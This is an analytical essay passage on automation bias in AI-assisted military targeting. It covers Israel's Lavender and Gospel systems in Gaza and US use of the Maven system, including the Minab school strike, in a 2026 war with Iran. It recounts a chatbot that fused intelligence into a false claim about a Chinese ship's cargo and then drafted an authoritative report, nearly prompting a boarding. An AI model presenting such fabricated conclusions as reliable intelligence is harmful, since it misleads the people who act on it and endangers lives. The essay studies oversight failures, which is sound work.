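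The same problem affects estimates of civilian harm. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit used software to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, which was enough to send the case to a commander. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and rough approximations. A commander who sees only the green light may accept a bad estimate without knowing how the software made it.

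Analysts did know when they were using AI, and they did not always trust it readily. A developer of Israeli targeting tools said in an interview for academic research that analysts often started from scratch if they thought a target came from "just the model". The developers therefore showed analysts the name of a respected colleague who had already checked the target, and the analysts trusted it more. This is one person's recollection, and the colleague's check may have improved the targets themselves as well as analysts' trust in them. Still, few reports from the field describe how people respond to the apparent source of a target, and in this one they preferred a human source.

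### Four explanations for quick approval

Orders may account for much of what B. described. Abraham's sources said that after the sample check, officers were "essentially asked" to treat it as an order when Lavender marked someone as a militant, without having to find out why it had marked the person or look at the raw intelligence. Officers who followed this instruction might have approved targets in seconds even if they distrusted the software. This explanation could be tested using the written instruction and the system's logs. If review times dropped abruptly on the day of the authorisation, in every unit that received it, orders would be the likely cause.

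Officers were also under pressure to produce targets. B. said superiors shouted at them to bring more, and an officer in the Guardian's report, quoted by Ynet, gave a similar account. Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Investigators could compare the same officers' decisions on days when the target bank was full and when it was nearly empty. Lowering the required score to refill the bank brings in weaker cases, so careful officers should reject more files on the nearly empty days. If they rejected fewer, pressure would explain their approvals better than a constant trust in the machine would.

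Permissive rules on civilian harm also made approval easier. A fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant meant that officers did not have to weigh each case. Mimran told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio had been one civilian for a high-level militant. According to B., the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. B. said the lower limit made attacks much harder because whole families were often at home. The rules therefore seem to have strongly affected which strikes went ahead. If they were the main reason officers approved strikes, approvals should have risen and fallen with the limit whether targets came from human analysts or from AI.

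But a high limit on civilian deaths does not by itself explain why officers spent so little time checking who the target was. One source said that verifying junior militants was not worth the time, and that the army accepted the risk of attacking the wrong person. This attitude differs from automation bias, because officers can knowingly accept a one-in-ten error rate without overestimating the machine's accuracy. They may have put too low a value on the lives of the people it wrongly marked.

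The best evidence for automation bias is B.'s description of how the checks changed. At first, officers checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but after seeing it get most cases right, they verified only the target's sex. Lyell and Coiera's review links similar carelessness to consistently accurate aids. But B. also said that the short check became the protocol, so the commanders who set the rule may have been the ones who were biased. If they applied the 90% result to the lower-scoring people added later, they would have relied on Lavender more than its accuracy warranted.

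To detect automation bias in individual officers, investigators would need target recommendations that later proved wrong, some from AI and some from human analysts, all reviewed by the same officers under the same orders and time pressure. If the officers had caught far more of the human errors, that would be strong evidence that they deferred more to the AI. If they had missed both kinds of error equally often, the orders, time pressure or rules would be more likely explanations. The military presumably has some of these records but has not published them.

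Human decisions unrelated to Lavender also produced very permissive bombing. The military counted 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. A source who had worked on earlier offensives told +972 Magazine that his superiors asked for tall buildings with half a floor they could link to Hamas. The policy of bombing such buildings came first, and people then looked for intelligence to justify it. The army expanded its use of Lavender after a similar decision, to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank. Comparing strikes before and after the army adopted Lavender would therefore mix the effect of AI with that of the policy on rank.

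Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, says in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026) that US military officials who analysed the Israeli approach thought Israel had complied with the law of war while "leaning in towards autonomous processes".

### More targets and less restraint

Even careful approval might not prevent enormous destruction. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that AI can erode restraint in war even if every target is lawful. The law of war never requires an army to attack every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral or practical reasons, and also because they cannot find and strike every target the law allows. Software that supplies targets much faster removes part of that practical limit, so destruction can approach the legal maximum.

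Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale with a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The same volumes show what happens to errors if some targets are wrong. The expected number of approved errors is

files proposed × share that are wrong × share of wrong files that officers approve.

Suppose that 20% of the human files are wrong and officers approve 60% of those. Suppose also that the AI is wrong only half as often and that officers, being wary of it, approve only half as large a share of its errors:

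- Human analysts: 100 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 wrong strikes a year.
- AI: 18,250 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 548 wrong strikes a year.

The AI is more accurate and the officers are more sceptical of it, yet wrong strikes increase about 46-fold. With the same officers, wrong strikes would fall back to 12 only if the AI's error rate dropped to about 0.2% of its files. These error and approval rates are invented, but the volume is plausible. The military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, less than four weeks into the war.

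Shereshevsky and Shany's argument applies even when targeting is free of errors. If each strike on a lawful target killed one civilian, 100 strikes would kill 100 civilians and 18,250 would kill 18,250. Each strike could still pass the legal test, because commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time. Among other responses, the two scholars explore a stricter test for strikes that rely on a decision-support system (DSS). The law could presume such a strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow that level of harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

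The argument is theoretical, but some of the testimony from Gaza fits it. Two people told the Washington Post that the Gospel let the campaign continue without interruption after the original target bank ran low. One of Abraham's sources said that if officers called off an attack, they moved straight to the next target, because "the targets never end". That would also limit what a sceptical officer could achieve by rejecting a target, since another would replace it.

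Shereshevsky leaves open whether Israel would have destroyed much less without these systems. A government determined to bomb widely might have recruited more analysts, accepted less evidence for each target or struck the same areas with less intelligence. Israel's strikes on power targets in the first five days suggest that it could find reasons to bomb many buildings without a list like Lavender's. But human analysts would probably have struggled to name tens of thousands of junior militants within weeks, since B. said Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

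## US use of AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. AI helped staff prepare targets at that speed, and officials insist that humans approved every strike. Two mistakes have since become the main American examples of deference to AI. In one, a chatbot's error in an intelligence report nearly led troops to board a Chinese ship. In the other, missiles hit a school in the city of Minab. That error came from an old human-made record, and AI's part in the strike is much less certain.

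### What Maven does and who approves its suggestions

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff turn it into targets. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, a speaker traces it to one man's idea of "a kind of Google Earth for war", in which a user clicks a white dot and gets coordinates to strike. Google did not renew its work on the project, so he took the idea to Palantir. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as transport, now have the system.

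*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and runs large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which people familiar with the operations described as central to the campaign. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which Maven identified possible targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people had previously moved these detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

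Accounts differ on how far the software chooses targets. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesperson for US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Manson that AI does the initial screening of data so that analysts can concentrate on verification. But Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets. Automation bias is most likely when analysts start from a conclusion, such as a ranked list of targets, rather than from sorted data that they must still use to build a case.

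According to every official account, humans make the final decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading up to them.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, since many people work at once and can prepare targets before a war starts, or how many targets AI proposed. The time needed to prepare proposed target lists, which includes assessing whether each target fits the operation's objectives, is a better sign of the pressure. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, people familiar with the Pentagon's review of Minab said staff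 had needed hours for this work in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped condense much of it into minutes.

The US military could have used some of the time saved to check targets. Reviewing recent satellite images of 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 trained analysts. That is a large number for the military, but not an impossible one. The amount of checking depended partly on how soon leaders wanted to begin and how many people they assigned to it.

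### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at a special operations command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

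The report spread through the US military, and officials began planning to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's anonymous sources said that the military had moved to intercept the vessel, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

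Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Their reason for looking again isn't public. The stakes may have prompted them, because few officers would want to board a Chinese ship based on one report. If so, they caught the error because the operation was unusual, and a building that was one of a thousand targets in a day would be less likely to get the same scrutiny.

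Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst's part if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without comparing it with the manifest. But nobody has published what the analyst asked, what the chatbot replied or what checks followed. The analyst may have already suspected the ship and asked the chatbot for evidence, which would be a different mistake.

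The officials who planned the boarding apparently did not know that AI was involved, so they were not deferring to it in the same sense. They trusted a familiar kind of document and the organisation behind it. They would probably have treated the false claim the same way if a human analyst had misread the manifest. The Israeli commanders who received intelligence without labels were in the same position.

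AI could still have made this failure more likely. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. The second use of AI, writing the report, may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst who writes a report by hand may notice that the evidence is thin when deciding how to word each claim and what to cite for it, but software can produce the finished document without that step.

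Labeling the conclusion as AI-generated might have prompted an earlier check, and showing the original manifest entry beside it would have let readers check it themselves. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there was no single standard for verifying the systems' output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One case is not enough to tell how often such errors happen. This one became public after somebody caught the error, and no one has published a count of AI-assisted reports with errors that went unnoticed, or a comparable count for reports written by people.

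### Old intelligence about the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. The US administration at first suggested that Iranian forces were responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

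The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed it walled off from the compound, with separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. People reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In February 2026 the database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

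Most of what is known about the cause comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many outlets have repeated its findings, but that is not independent confirmation. The evidence is much firmer for the outdated record than for the role of AI.

| Claim about the Minab strike | Evidence made public |
|---|---|
| The site visibly changed years before the strike | Commercial satellite images |
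| A 2019 warning never reached the targeting database | Anonymous officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence | Anonymous officials |
| Maven malfunctioned | None; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school as a target | None |

The third claim is the main evidence for automation bias. If staff skipped a check because they assumed Maven would warn them about old intelligence, they made an error of omission: they took the lack of an alert to mean that the record was sound. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", which suggests that Maven was never meant to give such warnings.

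An example with invented numbers shows how much such an assumption could matter. Suppose 2% of the records in a target list are out of date. If a system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the current ones, about 0.2% of the unflagged records will be out of date. If it cannot detect old records, the figure remains 2%. An officer who wrongly believes that the system is checking for them would therefore underestimate the share of outdated records about tenfold, even though the software has made no wrong recommendation.

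But the officials' account does not show that the people who handled this target made that assumption, or that they would otherwise have found the mistake. Earlier reviewers had missed it or failed to correct it, with no reported involvement of Maven. American targeting failed in a similar way in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's current address.

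The wider process had also lost some safeguards. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. A reviewer looking at recent images might have noticed the football pitch, regardless of what the database and Maven contained.

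The people who approved the strike deferred most clearly to an old human-made record, and the process left them little time to question it. Deference to Maven may have removed another chance to catch the error. Maven may also have contributed without anyone trusting it too much, because it made such a large first day of strikes possible, which meant more errors from outdated records.

Investigators could separate these explanations by comparing targets that staff prepared with and without Maven, from the same database and in the same week. If staff missed outdated records equally often in both groups, over-reliance on Maven would be an unlikely cause. Investigators might also learn from the system's logs whether anyone opened recent images of the school. Such evidence isn't always available. The Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes that reportedly killed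 civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon began its full inquiry into Minab in March 2026. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike for months. By October, other officials were saying that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the inquiry was nearly finished without the intelligence review, or the officials meant different parts of it. The review would be the natural place to establish why nobody corrected the record.

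The Straits Times reported in October that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was unfinished. The Senate's draft bill was also meant to compel the report's release.

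A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The White House rejected the criticism. The finding concerns whether the attack was lawful and doesn't settle whether staff relied too much on Maven. A commander has the same legal duty to verify a target whether the mistake began with a person or with software.

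### Whether an approval button shows control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One of them, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, questioned whether an approval button shows that a human is in control. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but no serving officer or Pentagon official.

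The military answers this criticism by saying that AI supports decisions and does not make them. Hawkins had said in March that Central Command's AI tools "assist human experts in a rigorous process", and Hegseth made a similar argument in the spring. This may be accurate, but it does not address the risk that people will believe false information from AI. In the case of the Chinese ship, AI only supplied a piece of information and humans made every decision that followed, but they nearly boarded the ship because they believed the information, which was false.

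Approval shows control only if the person approving could realistically have refused, which requires enough time, evidence that could reveal a mistake, and the authority to stop the strike. The officials who called off the boarding evidently had all three, though only just in time. For Minab, officials have described shortened timelines and missing information, but no public evidence shows what the approving commander saw. To demonstrate control, a military could insert known errors into training files, attribute some of the files to AI and others to human analysts, and publish how many of the flawed files its officers reject.

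### When the hunch comes first

Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to Central Command, has warned that a system asked to support a hunch can return thousands of items that seem to confirm it. The resulting error is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight. It differs from automation bias, in which a person too readily accepts a machine's suggestion, because the belief starts with the person. An approval button would not catch this error either.

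Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a warehouse contains missiles, and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. It finds 4,000 items, such as lorries arriving at night and calls from phones linked to soldiers. All of them are genuine. But in a district full of soldiers and lorries, a search like this might return that many items for 95% of missile stores and 90% of ordinary warehouses. The analyst's estimate should then rise only to

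(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 21%.

The 4,000 items would look persuasive but are almost worthless as evidence. Many might also repeat a single source. An old database entry that listed the Minab school as a military site could have been copied into summaries, maps and target lists, and a search for confirmation might have counted each copy separately. There is no evidence that this happened at Minab, but a large number of matches can be misleading in this way even when the software works as intended.

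People favored evidence that fit their expectations long before AI. The crew member on the Vincennes who reported a descending aircraft may have been fitting the data to an expected attack, and a commander who asks human analysts to support a theory may also get a one-sided answer. But analysts can find only a limited amount of evidence in an afternoon, and one of them may object that the theory is wrong. Software can search millions of records in seconds, and it may return only what the user requested unless someone designed it to look for contrary evidence.

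Telling officers how often a system's recommendations are wrong could reduce automation bias, but it would do little for an analyst whose system has accurately found 4,000 matching records. That analyst needs to see the evidence against the theory and how many matches a harmless site would produce. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The change is sensible, but the function can't find a warning stored in a system that Maven can't reach, and officers may check less themselves once they know about the function.

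Researchers could distinguish confirmation bias from deference to AI by giving two groups of analysts the same records and AI system, but telling one group that a building is probably a command post and the other that it is probably a clinic. Confirmation bias would make each group more confident in its starting belief, while deference would move both groups towards whatever the system recommended. Two more groups with the same starting beliefs, but with human researchers searching the records instead of the AI, would show how much of either effect was due to AI.
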